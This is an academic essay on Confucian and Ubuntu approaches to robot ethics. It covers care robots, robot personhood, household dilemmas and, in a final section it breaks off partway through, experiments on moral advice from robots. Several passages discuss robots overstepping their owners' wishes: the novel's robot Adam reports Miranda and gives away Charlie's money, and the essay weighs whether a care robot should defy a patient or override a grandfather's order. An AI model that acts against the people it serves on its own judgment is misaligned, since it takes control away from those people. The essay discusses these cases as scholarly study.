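Three of the five relationships in the *Matador* paper are unequal, and critics say that role ethics makes inequality look like duty. Zhu cites one of them, Higgins, who worries that strong demands to conform to roles can oppress sexual minorities and anyone else who plays a role in an unusual way. The problem is worst for the strictest form of the theory, whose founders, Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont, see human beings as "constituted by the roles they live" (quoted in *On Confucian Role Ethics*). If people are made up of their roles, it is hard to see on what basis they could reject one.

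The political theorists Daniel Bell and Pei Wang reply that every society has hierarchies and can choose only between just and unjust ones. As Zhu presents their account, rank must serve a morally desirable purpose, must not rest on noble birth, race, sex or religion, and must not violate basic human rights. Bell adds that principles from outside the roles must limit what people can be required to do in their roles. They also judge technology by whether it helps people live their roles well. They would support a machine that does the chores so that grown children have more time to care for their parents, but would restrict a cute robot that takes over all the care and ends up with the parents' affection.

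A robot that ranks below people passes the first tests easily, and Bell and Wang want all machines to be mere tools. But Zhu and his co-authors wrote in 2020 that Confucian robot ethics can succeed only if people recognise the robot as an agent. A person has little reason to feel ashamed in front of a tool. Zhu looks for a middle way in which designers make a robot humanlike only where its task requires it, as with a robot for autistic children. He warns that parents and nurses may trust such a robot too much and stop using their own judgment. A robot that rebukes people needs to seem like an agent, so it would carry this risk too.

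Harder cases arise when the robot has some authority over a person. Zhu imagines a robot that reminds a patient to take her medication, and she refuses. The robot's authority serves a good purpose, but its role as carer doesn't settle whether her health or her decision comes first. Zhu concludes that the robot needs more fundamental principles. This is sensible, and it means accepting much of Higgins's objection, because the role alone doesn't determine where the robot's authority ends.

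Robots can also strengthen one person's power over another. Zhu notes that an app that shows where a man's partner is may appeal to him because he cares about her safety, but it also lets him control her. The app would pass Bell and Wang's test if it were judged by its stated purpose, but someone would have to ask the person it tracks to find out whether it should pass.

A fair arrangement might need the same rule for everyone, whatever their rank, as Bell and Wang's example of self-driving cars shows. If only considerate owners set their cars to give way, reckless drivers will take advantage of them, and the considerate owners will change for the worse. Bell and Wang would therefore protect considerate drivers by making yielding the default in every car.

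In Confucian relationships, a minister may remonstrate with his ruler, and the ruler can feel ashamed. A robot that rebukes people doesn't offer this mutuality, because they can't make it ashamed. So if it wrongly accuses a worker of padding his hours, the firm must give him a person who will hear his side and can overrule the robot.

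## What would Ubuntu ask of a robot, and could a robot belong?

The Confucian robots mostly deal with one person at a time, as tutors, carers or teammates. An Ubuntu robot would have a place in a whole family or village, so its designers must decide who speaks for the group. A harder question for them is whether the robot could be one of those through whom others become persons.

### Goals from the group

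Coeckelbergh imagines a robot that would act because "we" think something needs doing, whereas a companion robot usually acts because its owner wants something. The group would give the robot its role and goals, perhaps through individuals, and the robot would learn the community's customs much as a child does. It would help people because they belong to the group, and anyone who saw it as a threat would fear more for the community's way of life than for themselves.

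Suppose a grandmother lives with her daughter's family and asks the household robot to bring supper to her room. A robot designed to serve individuals brings it. An Ubuntu robot might consider that the family eats together and wants her at the table, and offer to help her down the stairs instead. That is kinder than bringing the meal if she is lonely and only afraid of the stairs, but if she can't stand her son-in-law, the robot has taken sides against her. Coeckelbergh doesn't explain how a robot should decide what "we" think when one of us disagrees. Gyekye wanted people to be free to question their community's values, which would be harder in a house where a robot pressed the majority's view every evening.

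### What is left for the engineer?

Coeckelbergh says that an Ubuntu robot may technically be the same artefact as a Western one. He relies on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that the meaning of a word depends on how people use it. "Water!" can be a request, a warning or the answer to a quiz question, depending on what the speakers are doing. Wittgenstein called such activities language games, and he called the way of living they belong to a form of life. Coeckelbergh thinks robots get their meaning in the same way. A robot that serves coffee has to follow the local rules for serving it. If guests expect the eldest to get the first cup and the robot serves the youngest first, they will conclude that it can't do the job.

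This is plausible for the robot's body but not for its program. Coeckelbergh grants that the Ubuntu robot's programming and learning would draw on different customs, though he doesn't think software is the main thing. But a robot that obeys its registered owner needs new software, which engineers can build, before it can take goals from a family. It has to recognise several people, store what each is allowed to decide and what they have agreed, and follow a procedure when they disagree. It also has to learn from the people around it, for example by watching who gets the first cup.

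The emphasis on use still matters for testing. The same robot, running the same program, could keep a scattered family in touch or let one brother watch all the others. A laboratory test couldn't show which, so the developers would have to return after some months to see how people were using it.

Coeckelbergh considers a robot successful if it plays the relevant games well, but such a robot could still do harm. In the village where daughters leave school at fourteen, a well-adapted robot would help to fetch them home. Coeckelbergh denies that a practice is acceptable just because it is customary. He wants communities and philosophers to evaluate what robots do, and he expects robots to change customs as well as follow them. A robot that conducted weddings, for example, would slightly change what a wedding is. He offers no test for telling good changes from bad ones, but Metz's principle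 could serve as one.

Coeckelbergh also considers whether anyone needs an Ubuntu robot. Critics might say that Africa needs clean water more, or that companies would use such robots to exploit people. He sees some truth in these objections, but answers that the West probably needs the Ubuntu robot most, because individualism has served it badly. He suggests it could even be an art project. The Ubuntu robot is therefore partly a way of getting Westerners to think about how they live, which leaves it open to the charge of appropriation. This aim may also explain why he says so little about procedures.

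### Machines that judge people

Mhlambi measures personhood by relationships rather than rationality, and is concerned with automated decisions. Suppose a machine in a benefits office turns a woman away because her income records are incomplete. If Mhlambi is right, the office may have wronged her by treating her as a set of records and ignoring everyone who knows her, even if the facts were correct. This differs from the usual complaint, which would be that the machine got the facts about her wrong.

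The right remedy is less clear. If the office let neighbours vouch for applicants, it would favour people with many friends, which is why Metz defended impersonal procedures in government. A more modest remedy would let the woman bring someone who knows her situation before the decision becomes final, while the rules for granting benefits stay the same for everyone.

Relational thinking also changes what counts as consent. In the usual model, as the University of Cape Town describes it, privacy is a person's right to control access to their data, and consenting once makes collecting it legitimate. The relational objection is that data about one person affects others too. The grandmother may agree to the household robot's camera, but it also films the nurse and the grandchildren's friends. The university notes that relational accounts are not limited to Ubuntu, and the objection doesn't depend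 on any African premise.

Metz has argued that AI should not maximise utility, and his theory of friendship already gives two reasons for this. One is that a maximising machine would use any effective means, including very unfriendly ones, like a doctor who kills one patient for her organs. The other is that it would break existing ties for a small gain in utility. For example, a hospital robot that assigns beds might be able to treat slightly more people by sending an old couple to different wards. If it honours friendship, it has a strong reason to keep them together, even though they count for no more than anyone else.

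An engineer could program the ban on very unfriendly means as a hard constraint. The reason to keep the couple together is harder to program, because the program would have to specify how many additional patients would justify separating them. Metz's principle doesn't provide that number, just as it didn't establish how many strangers outweigh the mother in the case of the daughter by the water.

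### Replacing people

*Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots* (Friedman, 2022) opens with Chuck, a Texan shown in a 2019 documentary drinking coffee and taking a road trip with Harmony, a humanoid sex robot, as if they were becoming a couple. On Friedman's reading of Ubuntu, only humane relations with other human beings can make Chuck a better person. She identifies three marks of such relations, equality, reciprocity and solidarity, and argues that Chuck can't have any of them with Harmony.

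Chuck and Harmony aren't equals, because Harmony is not human and people designed it for their own use. Their relationship isn't reciprocal, because Harmony can imitate affection but not feel it. Solidarity, as Metz defines it, involves investing emotion in someone else, which Chuck may do but Harmony cannot. Friedman limits these claims to present-day robots. She also takes Ubuntu as a starting point without defending or criticising it, so a reader who doesn't accept Ubuntu has little reason to accept her conclusion.

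Friedman worries that robots may crowd out people, meaning that someone sees much less of other people because of a robot. She doesn't claim that every attachment to a robot is bad. She collects several accounts of how crowding out might happen. Joanna Bryson points out that people have limited time and attention for relationships. John Danaher fears that people who get their pleasures at home will stop going out and acting as responsible agents. The team behind Kaspar, a robot meant to help autistic children engage with other people, worried that some children might find the robot more comfortable and never move on to people. Nyholm (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, adds that some Japanese men have shown less interest in human partners because they could have a "virtual girlfriend". Most of these accounts describe fears rather than measured effects.

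The requirement of reciprocity is too strict. A woman who nurses her father through advanced dementia may get nothing back, not even recognition, yet few people would deny that nursing him can make her a better person. Wiredu's villagers likewise go on helping the addict who has nothing left to give. Friedman can reply that the father and the addict are still human beings, but then their humanity makes the relationship humane, and reciprocity is unnecessary.

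A better reason to worry about Chuck is that Harmony makes no demands on him. A human partner gets ill, disagrees, needs an apology and sometimes deserves forgiveness, and people become more patient or generous by dealing with this. A manufacturer could program a robot to sulk, but its owner could presumably turn that off.

Wright (2022) concludes in *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots*, a summary of Friedman's article, that people shouldn't replace human relationships with robots until they can treat robots as equals. On Friedman's argument, equal treatment isn't enough, because Chuck could treat Harmony as his equal in every way and it still wouldn't care about him. Wright also mentions that sex robots might help people recover from sexual trauma in a controlled setting, though he thinks the dangers far outweigh this possible benefit from an Ubuntu perspective.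 Friedman's argument seems to leave room for such a use if it leads people back to relationships with each other. Kaspar could meet the same condition, and researchers could check by counting how often the children talk to other people before and after they get the robot.

### The design guidance

These authors don't offer a common code, but their arguments lead to some fairly specific advice, particularly when combined with *The Moral Standing of Social Robots* (2022), which Jecker and Atuire wrote with the Ghanaian philosopher Martin Ajei.

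- Settle who may give the robot goals on the group's behalf, and give every member a way to object.
- Let people from the community teach the robot its customs and judge how well it follows them. Coeckelbergh recommends participatory design, in which the people affected help to design the machine, and he wants people from Ubuntu cultures to have a say in how its makers interpret Ubuntu.
- Fit the robot to the particular people it will live among. Jecker and Atuire avoid the word "user" because Klara, their main example, is more than an object that someone uses.
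- Do not build it mainly to predict and change people's behaviour for profit.
- Ask everyone it records for consent, including visitors.
- Never let it use very unfriendly means, however great the benefit, and have it respect the ties between the people it serves.
- Check whether people see more or less of each other once it has arrived, and withdraw it if it is replacing them.

Much of this would be good advice under almost any ethical theory. A utilitarian could accept the last point because loneliness makes people unhappy. The advice to take goals from the group owes the most to Ubuntu, but it is also the riskiest, since a robot that follows the group can help it bully someone. It also fits badly with the market, because companies mostly sell robots to individuals, who may not want to pay for a machine that overrules them.

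### Klara and Adam

Friedman treats the robot only as an obstacle to humans becoming persons, but Jecker and Atuire argue that a robot could become a person itself. By "person" they mean a being with high moral standing, often including a right to life. They make their case with robots from two novels.

In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021), a family buys Klara as an "artificial friend" for Josie, a seriously ill girl. Josie's mother has already lost one child, and she plans for Klara to take Josie's place if Josie dies. The scientist preparing the substitution assures her that there is nothing inside Josie that a robot couldn't continue. Klara eventually decides that what made Josie special was inside the people who loved her rather than inside Josie.

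Jecker and Atuire agree that Klara could not *be* Josie, but they think she could be a person in the way Josie is. They apply Menkiti's idea that personhood comes in degrees. Klara fills her role well, is loyal and kind, and becomes close to the whole household. On this view, her personhood does not depend on whether she feels anything or on her technical quality. The manager of the shop that sold her admits she never warmed to the newer, more advanced models.

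Adam, the robot in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me* (2019), is conscious, brilliant and morally strict. He lives with Charlie and Charlie's girlfriend, Miranda. Years before, a man raped Miranda's closest friend, who then killed herself, and Miranda lied under oath to get him convicted. Adam reports her, and she goes to prison, which endangers the couple's plan to adopt a small boy. Adam also gives to charity the money he has earned on Charlie's computer, though the couple depend on that money, and Charlie destroys him with a hammer.

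A utilitarian would count Adam as a person because he can suffer, and a Kantian because he can reason about morality. Jecker and Atuire do not consider him a person, because he never became part of a human community and showed Miranda neither loyalty nor mercy. They presume that he gave the money away after calculating how to do the most good, which would make him the kind of maximising machine that Metz warned about.

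But Adam is a doubtful example of an unattached robot. In the novel he falls in love with Miranda and writes poems for her, and she and Charlie miss him after his destruction. He also did what many people would call the right thing. If a robot's standing depends on staying close to the people around it, a robot that reported a violent father would have less standing than one that covered up for him. Jecker and Atuire avoid part of this conclusion by saying that a robot that helped people commit terrible crimes would not be a person, however well it got on with them. But they don't explain what happens to a robot that loses its place in a family by refusing to help.

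Jecker and Atuire's test for personhood also changes during the article. At one point a robot must both commune with people and have social virtues such as kindness. Later they write that joining the community "and/or" contributing to it is enough. A family might adore a robot dog that does nothing for anybody, and a rescue robot might save lives in a town where everyone fears it. If both conditions are necessary, neither robot is a person, but if either is sufficient, both are. Jecker and Atuire also list rationality as necessary for personhood under Ubuntu, yet say that Klara could arguably have become a person with far less intelligence.

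### Josie or Klara?

Jecker and Atuire then imagine that someone can save either Josie or Klara, but not both. They would save Josie, and they think a robot should too, if other things are equal. They justify this by arguing that the standard for personhood is how well a being relates to *humans*. They reject the argument that people may favour their own kind, because robots could use it to favour robots.

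To test this, they invent Klara-Q+, a robot that relates to Josie better than any human could. They still rank it below humans because, they say, people set the standard and judge from a human point of view. They find support in the behaviour of American soldiers in Iraq, who gave medals and funerals to PackBots, the robots the army sent to defuse bombs so that no soldier had to. This shows that people can be fond of a machine and still rank it below a human being, but not that the machine has any standing. Puzio (2024), in *Not Relational Enough*, recounts that owners of AIBO, a robotic dog, also held funerals when their dogs stopped working.

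The ranking of Klara-Q+ is hard to defend. If relating well to people determines standing, Klara-Q+ should rank above Josie. If being human settles the matter, standing doesn't depend on relating well. Jecker and Atuire add that they would save a robot rather than an unreformable Hitler, because things are not equal when someone has committed genocide. Few people will object, but this means a human's conduct can count against him. A bad-tempered hermit who has never helped anyone has not committed genocide, but he relates to people much worse than Klara does. Wiredu and Gyekye could save him without hesitation, since they give everyone basic standing. Jecker and Atuire agree that people remain objects of moral concern even when they behave badly, but this concern can't come from relating well.

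They also have to answer the charge of speciesism, or unjustified favouritism towards one's own species. They borrow a reply from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who says that the "tie of birth" connects people to other human beings. McMahan admits that a Martian would lack this reason to favour humans. A robot lacks it too, so the tie of birth can't explain why a robot should save Josie before Klara. A designer has a simpler explanation: people build robots to protect people. That is a good reason for the rule, but it leaves open what Klara is owed.

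Gordon's (2022) commentary, *The African Relational Account of Social Robots: a Step Back?*, quotes the rule that humans and robots should both save the human. Gordon is inclined to grant moral and legal personhood to robots like the ones in the article, though he thinks this may happen only in the distant future. In earlier work, which Jecker and Atuire quote, he held that a machine should have full moral standing if its moral reasoning matches that of human beings. On that view, Adam remains a person even after Charlie and Miranda turn against him.

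This is the main advantage of basing standing on what a being is like. Jecker and Atuire accept that a robot's standing depends on the community, and even welcome it, because they want people to still be able to shut down a dangerous robot. They add one limit, from the Bulsa people of Ghana, who hold that beings with a relationship to humans deserve some respect. People could therefore deactivate Adam but shouldn't smash his head in.

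### What could anyone owe Klara?

Friedman disagrees with Jecker and Atuire about current machines less than their conclusions suggest. Jecker and Atuire write that today's robots are not like Klara, and Friedman leaves aside robots that might one day have human capacities. They do disagree about whether behaviour is enough. In Friedman's view, a robot that only simulates care gives nothing back. Jecker and Atuire cite a study of robotic caregivers that argues care depends on expressive behaviour and the surroundings it creates, not on what the carer feels.

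Each side is more convincing about one direction of the relationship. A patient whom a robot feeds gently and on time has received care, whatever is going on inside the machine. But Josie can help Klara for Klara's own sake, as Metz's solidarity requires, only if things can go well or badly for Klara. At the end of the novel, Klara sits in a junkyard. If she is a person, Josie's family has done something terrible. If nothing can be good or bad for her, it is difficult to say what they should have done instead, except perhaps for the sake of people who were fond of her.

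Jecker and Atuire reply that many African traditions recognise duties to ancestors, who are not sentient either, for as long as the ancestors have a living connection with the community. This is their best argument against requiring sentience. But unlike robots, the ancestors were once human beings with wishes of their own, and for many believers they still belong to the community.

Members of a community can also hold each other responsible, as the Akan do when someone keeps missing the road building. Nyholm describes a care robot that tells an old woman what to wear for the weather. One day its advice is wrong and she falls ill. Her family complains, and the company points to small print saying that people use the robot at their own risk. The robot had taken on the role of a concerned relative, but nobody could reproach it, and nobody had agreed to answer for it. Even under Kim and Strudler's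 proposal, which gives robots role-obligations but no rights, someone would have to answer for a robot that failed in its role.

### Relational standing with and without Ubuntu

More recent work on relationships with machines often reaches similar conclusions from other premises. Puzio calls her approach "eco-relational" because it covers animals, robots and the rest of the world people live in. She mentions Ubuntu as support, along with sub-Saharan ideas of a "web of life" in which even a river deserves moral consideration because other lives depend on it. Mhlambi similarly extends Ubuntu to nature and the ancestors. But Puzio's own argument rests mainly on phenomenology, the European philosophical study of lived experience. The web of life is also a weaker argument for robots than for rivers, since few lives depend on a household robot.

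In *Artefacts of Change*, Friedman (2025) asks how humanoid robots may alter the norms of people's relationships with technology, each other and themselves. Her advice, which doesn't depend on Ubuntu, is to think about this now, while the robots are still rudimentary, because harm is hard to undo once a technology is entrenched.

Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, come closest to Jecker and Atuire. Both pairs discuss Klara and Adam, and both base moral consideration on relationships because nobody can verify whether a machine is conscious. But Pasandi and Pasandi draw on feminist ethics and on posthumanism, which rejects a sharp boundary between humans and everything else. They propose graduated levels of consideration for machines and a mandatory "relational impact assessment" of products such as companion chatbots.

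Pasandi and Pasandi cite an experiment with 1,163 participants, in which four features made people more willing to give an AI moral consideration: a physical body, helpful social behaviour, independent decisions and expressions of emotion. They take this as direct support for their approach. The experiment shows what makes people more willing to give moral consideration, but a company could add all four features to a machine just to increase sales.

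Their evidence about harm to people is more useful. They cite a Harvard Business School study of the companion app Replika, which found that users' mental health got worse after the company changed the companions' personalities. Companies therefore have reason to be careful with such changes, whether or not a companion has standing of its own.

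## What would each approach have a robot do in the same situation?

So far each approach has mostly appeared with its own examples, such as trolleys for Liu and villages for Ubuntu, so the table applies them all to the same household problems to make the differences easier to see. The golden rule comes in two versions. In the plain version, the robot's designer asks what they would want in the other person's place, because the robot itself wants nothing. In the other, sometimes called the platinum rule, the robot treats people as they want to be treated. The Confucian approach includes Liu's seven rules and the older texts on how children should treat ageing parents, which her code leaves out. The table gives initial answers, several of which change with the family or the neighbourhood.

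| | A mother hides a fall from her daughter | A relative or a stranger in greater need | A lonely man's evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain golden rule | Depends whose place the designer imagines | Help the stranger | Keep him company |
| Platinum rule | Keep quiet | Help the stranger | Keep him company |
| Liu's rules | Undecided | Stay with the relative, unless rule 4 overrides rule 1 | Keep him company, with no advice unless he asks |
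| Ubuntu guidance | Get the mother to tell | Help the stranger, unless the needs are close | Bring in other people |

### The fall

An old woman who lives alone slips in her kitchen. Her care robot helps her up and finds only a bruise. She asks it not to tell her daughter.

All the approaches allow the robot to suggest that the mother tell her daughter herself. They differ on what it should do if she refuses. Under the plain golden rule, a designer who imagines being the mother will probably want the robot to stay silent, but one who imagines being the daughter will want to know, and the rule gives no way to choose between them.

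Under the platinum rule, the robot keeps quiet about the bruise because the mother has said she wants it to. The daughter wants the opposite, but it is sensible to put the mother first because the bruise is hers. That reason comes from an idea about privacy, though, not from the rule. The mother's wish may also rest on a mistake. Perhaps she fears that her daughter will move her into a home, when the daughter would only put up a handrail. To find out, the robot would have to ask the daughter, and it could hardly do that without revealing the secret.

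Liu's second rule forbids the robot to impose on people what they want least when it has other options. An invented example shows why this rule doesn't settle what the robot should do. Suppose telling would do the mother 4 units of harm, through embarrassment and lost independence, and remove any further risk. Silence would do no harm today but leave a 10% chance of a second, much worse fall, which would do her 30 units of harm and the daughter 15, through grief and guilt. The robot could instead ask a nurse to visit, which would do the mother 1 unit of harm and lower the risk to 2%.

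| Invented figures | Worst outcome for the mother | Expected harm to the mother | Expected harm to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the daughter | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Say nothing | 30 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Ask a nurse to visit | 31 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The first comparison is between telling and staying silent. If rule 2 means avoiding the worst outcome, the robot tells, because a harm of 4 is better than a harm of 30. If it means minimizing the mother's expected harm, the robot multiplies 30 by the 10% chance of a bad fall, gets 3, and stays silent because 3 is less than 4. Liu's wording fits the worst-outcome reading better, but on that reading the robot would tell even if the chance of a bad fall were one in a million, so it would report nearly everything. On the expected-harm reading, the robot would tell once the chance rose above 4 in 30, or about 13%, and a care robot probably could not estimate the risk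 that precisely. The robot would also tell if it counted the daughter, and rule 2 gives it no reason to leave her out.

Choosing the nurse results in the lowest expected harm, whether or not harm to the daughter is counted. But a robot that considers only the worst outcomes would call the daughter, because a bad fall remains possible after the nurse's visit.

Liu's other rules don't help much. Rule 1 depends on who gave the robot its role. Its job is different if the daughter bought it to alert her to falls than if the mother hired it to help her stay independent. Rule 3 requires the robot to be trustworthy, but it can't be trustworthy to both women once the daughter calls to ask how her mother's day went.

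*Analects* 13.18, the passage about the stolen sheep, would better fit a robot that told the daughter about the fall and kept the news from an insurance company than one that kept it from the daughter. The son in the passage would be hiding a theft from the authorities, while the old woman has done nothing wrong and wants to hide her fall from a member of her family.

Elder's *What Confucian Ethics Can Teach Us About Designing Caregiving Robots* follows the philosopher Yong Huang's reading, on which Confucius recommended that a son conceal his father's wrongdoing in order to keep his father's trust. That trust makes the son the person best placed to correct him. The robot in the kitchen needs the mother's trust too, because if it secretly rings the daughter, the mother may hide her next fall from the robot as well.

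In the texts Elder collects, a child should correct a parent in a low tone, with a pleasant expression and a soft voice. The texts are less clear about how long the child should keep trying, and scholars disagree about the second half of *Analects* 4.18. Huang thinks a child whose parents won't listen should stay respectful but keep trying, so a robot built on that reading would bring up the fall again at breakfast. Others think the child should not go against the parents.

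Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BC, gave three grounds for children to disobey their parents: that obedience would endanger the parents, disgrace them, or lead to an uncivilised life. Elder extends the idea to carers in general and concludes that care sometimes requires not following instructions. The robot should tell on grounds of safety if silence really endangers the mother, but the figures don't settle whether a 10% risk is dangerous enough.

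Silence has a Confucian precedent as well. The legendary king Shun married without asking his parents, who would have refused. Mencius defends this partly on the grounds that giving up marriage would have made Shun bitter towards them. Elder takes this to show that caring for parents includes protecting the affection that makes the care possible. By that standard, the robot's choice depends on what these two women are like. If the daughter answers every piece of bad news by talking about nursing homes, the robot's reports will soon spoil her visits. But if she learns at the hospital that the robot had known about two earlier falls, she may find it hard to forgive her mother.

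Older people may not welcome a robot that overrules them. Elder discusses focus groups in which Draper and Sorell asked older people, relatives and professional carers about Nina, a fictional woman of 70 who has become rude since a stroke. Her daughter dreads visiting, and two cleaners have quit. Nina's robot withholds its help until she says please. Opinions were mixed, but many participants, especially the older ones, thought a mere robot should not try to control her. Draper and Sorell disagreed, because better manners would help Nina return to ordinary social life. Elder instead justifies intervening by Nina's relationship with her daughter, which would still matter if Nina were dying and had no social life to return to. The participants were judging a robot that taught manners, and they might have been more tolerant of one that broke a confidence to keep someone safe.

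An Ubuntu robot takes its goals from the family, so its response depends on what they agreed when it arrived. If everyone, including the mother, agreed that it should report falls, she can't cancel that alone, but she can ask them all to reconsider. Without an agreement, Metz's standard of friendship gives reasons both for and against telling the daughter. Staying silent excludes her from something she would want to help with, but telling her in secret treats the mother as a problem for others to manage. If a neighbour looks in every morning, that neighbour may be the right person to tell. Otherwise, the daughter may be the only one who can act on the news.

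Whoever installs the robot could avoid much of this by asking the mother on the first day what it should report, and to whom. That wouldn't help if she later became too forgetful to remember agreeing.

### Should a robot be looking after her at all?

The usual case for robots in eldercare is that patients live longer, often with chronic diseases, while care homes are short of staff. Wheeler (2022), in *Confucianism and the Ethics of Social Robots in Eldercare*, notes that the ethical debate has mostly relied on Western theories, such as utilitarianism and rights theories, although East Asian institutions already use these robots. He argues that the existing arguments do not justify the robots on Confucian grounds. He doesn't think Confucianism opposes technology, however, and he accepts technical solutions in the right circumstances. He sets out a three-part protocol for institutions considering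 a robot for patients and families who live by Confucian values. That the old woman likes her robot would therefore not be enough to justify it.

Sun and Li (2025), in *The Realization and Limitations of "Filial Piety Ethics" in Robotic Caregiving*, are more hopeful. They distinguish shallow, deep and good care by robots, and match these levels to children's three traditional duties to support, please and respect their parents. The last match, to respect, is the doubtful one. Confucius complained that people who merely feed their parents do no more for them than for dogs and horses (*Analects* 2.7), and a robot can lift and feed someone without having any attitude toward her.

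Elder avoids this difficulty by leaving the respect to the daughter. The robot does some of the work, and takes some of the shouting if the mother is like Nina, so that the daughter can visit without resentment. The robot's value then depends on the daughter's visits, which a care home could check. If she visits as often as before and stays longer, the robot is helping her to be a good daughter. A Confucian has good reason to take it away if she stops coming because the robot will let her know when anything happens.

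### The grandfather and the cyclist

A household robot is bandaging a grandfather's cut hand when a car hits a cyclist outside. The street is otherwise empty, and the cyclist is bleeding badly.

A designer who imagines being in each person's place will send the robot outside, since almost anyone would rather wait with a cut hand than bleed in the road. The platinum rule leads to the same answer if the robot gives everyone's wants equal weight, but a robot that learns wants from the people it lives with may not. After a year it has learned the grandfather's preferences, down to how he takes his tea, but none of the cyclist's. Elder mentions the film *Robot & Frank*, in which a care robot adapts to the interests of an old jewel thief and ends up helping him with a robbery, at the expense of people whose wants it never learned.

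Both versions of the golden rule also set no limit on how much a robot must do for others. In a large city somebody is always worse off than the grandfather, so a robot that followed either version strictly would seldom be at home to help him.

Liu's rules set a very tight limit on when the robot must help. Its role is to serve the household, and a robot that happens to be near an accident has no duty to act. Liu supports this with a saying of Confucius from the *Zuozhuan*, an ancient chronicle, that it is better to guard one's station than to guard the Way. The philosopher Kam-por Yu explained to her that the Way depends on many people each doing their own role, so not everyone should aim at it directly. This is a good reason for the robot to finish the bandage if paramedics are two minutes away, but a poor one on a country road where no ambulance will come for an hour. There, as with the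 child at the well, only rule 4 could send the robot out.

Confucians have long had to defend putting family first. The Mohists, a rival school, objected that people should care about everyone impartially. Mencius replied, in Elder's account, that people develop their capacity to care within the family and can then extend it to others, including through political institutions that look after the old and vulnerable. A robot doesn't learn to care this way, so its only reason to prefer the grandfather is the weaker one that the family relies on it.

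Suppose the grandfather orders the robot to stay. Obeying would disgrace him, which is one of Xunzi's grounds for disobedience, so a good grandson would go outside anyway. If the grandson is at home, he can hold the bandage while the robot goes. So a robot modelled on Xunzi's filial child might help the cyclist, while one that strictly followed Liu's first rule would not.

Coeckelbergh wants an Ubuntu robot to serve the interests of the family, the group and the community, as though these always coincided. Here the family wants the robot to stay indoors, while the community presumably wants the cyclist to survive. A robot that supports people only as members of the group has no reason to help an outsider. Metz's version of Ubuntu handles this case better because it grants the cyclist dignity whether or not he belongs to the group. The problem hardly arises in a village, where the cyclist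 is probably related to someone in the community, but a city family using Coeckelbergh's version would have to decide how many people "we" includes.

The approaches differ more when the needs are close. Suppose the cyclist has only sprained his wrist, which is slightly worse than the grandfather's cut. If the robot compares only the two injuries, it should still go under either golden rule. Liu's rules let it finish the bandage, and so does Metz's principle, since the robot would be honouring the ties of the family it serves. Most people would probably agree with letting it finish, and small differences in need are much more common than emergencies like a cyclist bleeding in the road.

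### The lonely man's evenings

A 58-year-old man has moved to a new city for work and knows nobody there. He asks his companion robot to talk and play cards with him every day from supper until bedtime.

None of the approaches gives the robot much reason to refuse his request tonight. They differ on what it should do if he still knows nobody after six months. In his place, most designers would want the company, and many would also want a friend who occasionally pushed them to go out. The plain golden rule therefore permits either a robot that only keeps him company or one that also encourages him to go out.

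Under the platinum rule, the robot keeps dealing the cards. But the robot also helps to form the man's wants. Every pleasant evening at home makes a colleague's invitation a little less tempting, so a robot that is good at filling his time may make him want more of its company. The designer has to decide whether to go by what the man wanted before he bought the robot, what he wants now, or what he will wish in five years that he had done.

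Liu's robot would also deal the cards, because companionship is its role. It helps people improve only when they ask, so it isn't allowed to suggest unprompted that he join a choir. The robot friend that Zhu's group describes is freer to speak up, though its duty to remonstrate concerns wrongdoing, and staying in every evening isn't obviously wrong.

Chinese philosophers have argued about companion robots directly, though mostly about robots as sexual or romantic partners. Fang Xudong, one of Liu's critics, defended them in 2024 on Confucian grounds. According to Qiu and Cheng's *Would Confucianism Support Companion Robots?* (2025), he argues that a machine can have the traditional virtues of a wife, which are gentleness, obedience and loyalty, and that since it is a thing, nobody wrongs a woman by using it. Qiu and Cheng reply that early Confucians put respect at the centre of marriage and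 expected it from the husband too. They cite a finding that 35.3% of Chinese women aged 18 to 29 preferred companion robots for emotional bonds without sex, against 33.3% of men. The gap is too small to show much about the sexes, but the finding does count against treating an obedient wife as everyone's ideal companion.

Qiu and Cheng object that such robots encourage self-deception. The owner has to see the robot as someone who responds to him in order to feel loved, but as property in order to owe it nothing. This accurately describes some romantic attachments to machines, but it fits the card player less well, because he can enjoy the game and the conversation without believing that the robot is fond of him. Their other objection, that a robot cannot bear children or raise them within a family, would apply equally to keeping a dog for company.

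Qiu and Cheng also object that companion robots will weaken families further in China, where registered marriages fell by 20.5% in 2024, to 6.106 million. That figure does not show that robots contributed to the decline. Their conclusion is milder than their objections. They say robots may relieve the symptoms of isolation but cannot replace the warmth of a family. That would allow the card games, provided the man has a family to go back to or some prospect of finding company.

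An Ubuntu robot would try to involve other people. For example, it might suggest a game that needs four players and offer to invite the neighbours. This follows from Friedman's concern that robots crowd out the human relationships through which people become better. Coeckelbergh predicts that people are unlikely to accept robots designed to relieve loneliness where they can still find companionship in the community. He cites no survey to support this, and people can be lonely in close communities too.

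The Ubuntu advice therefore depends heavily on who is available. If the neighbours would welcome a fourth player, a robot that never mentions them lets the man down. If he works nights and everyone he knows lives a thousand miles away, the robot may be his only company for now, and limiting his time with it would leave him alone. The hardest case is a man whose community has rejected him, for instance because he is gay. A robot that took its goals from that community might keep steering him back towards people who despise him, when he needs help finding different ones.

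## Does role-based moral advice from a robot change what people do?

Since 2021, a team that includes Zhu and Williams has run experiments in which a robot gives people moral advice just before they have to act. The researchers measured what people did, which is better evidence of whether the advice works than participants' ratings of what a robot said, the main measure in the Colorado studies of refusals.

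The robot gives up to three kinds of advice. In rule-based advice, meant to represent deontology, it tells people that an act is wrong or that they are obliged to do something. In identity-based advice, meant to represent virtue ethics, it tells them what sort of person the act would make them. In role-based advice, meant to represent Confucian role ethics, it tells them what a good member of some group would do.

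### Counting small words

In *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms*, Wen, Kim and colleagues had 316 American online workers do a tedious task, counting how often "a", "an" and "the" appeared in two passages from an 1847 book about trades. A small humanoid robot, Nao, introduced the task on video and spoke again between the two passages. It thanked the control group and told them to carry on. It also reminded the rule-based group that they were "obligated to provide high quality data" if they accepted payment, and the role-based group that "a good paid research participant helps researchers by providing high quality data".

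The researchers measured accuracy and time, and used a 21-question survey to ask people how they felt about doing a paid job well. Answering the survey might change how people worked, so they ran four experiments with the survey in different places. The last two columns of the table give Bayes factors for whether the robot's message made any difference.

| | Order of events | People | Accuracy | Attitude to the work |
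|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Survey, count, message, survey, count | 55 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
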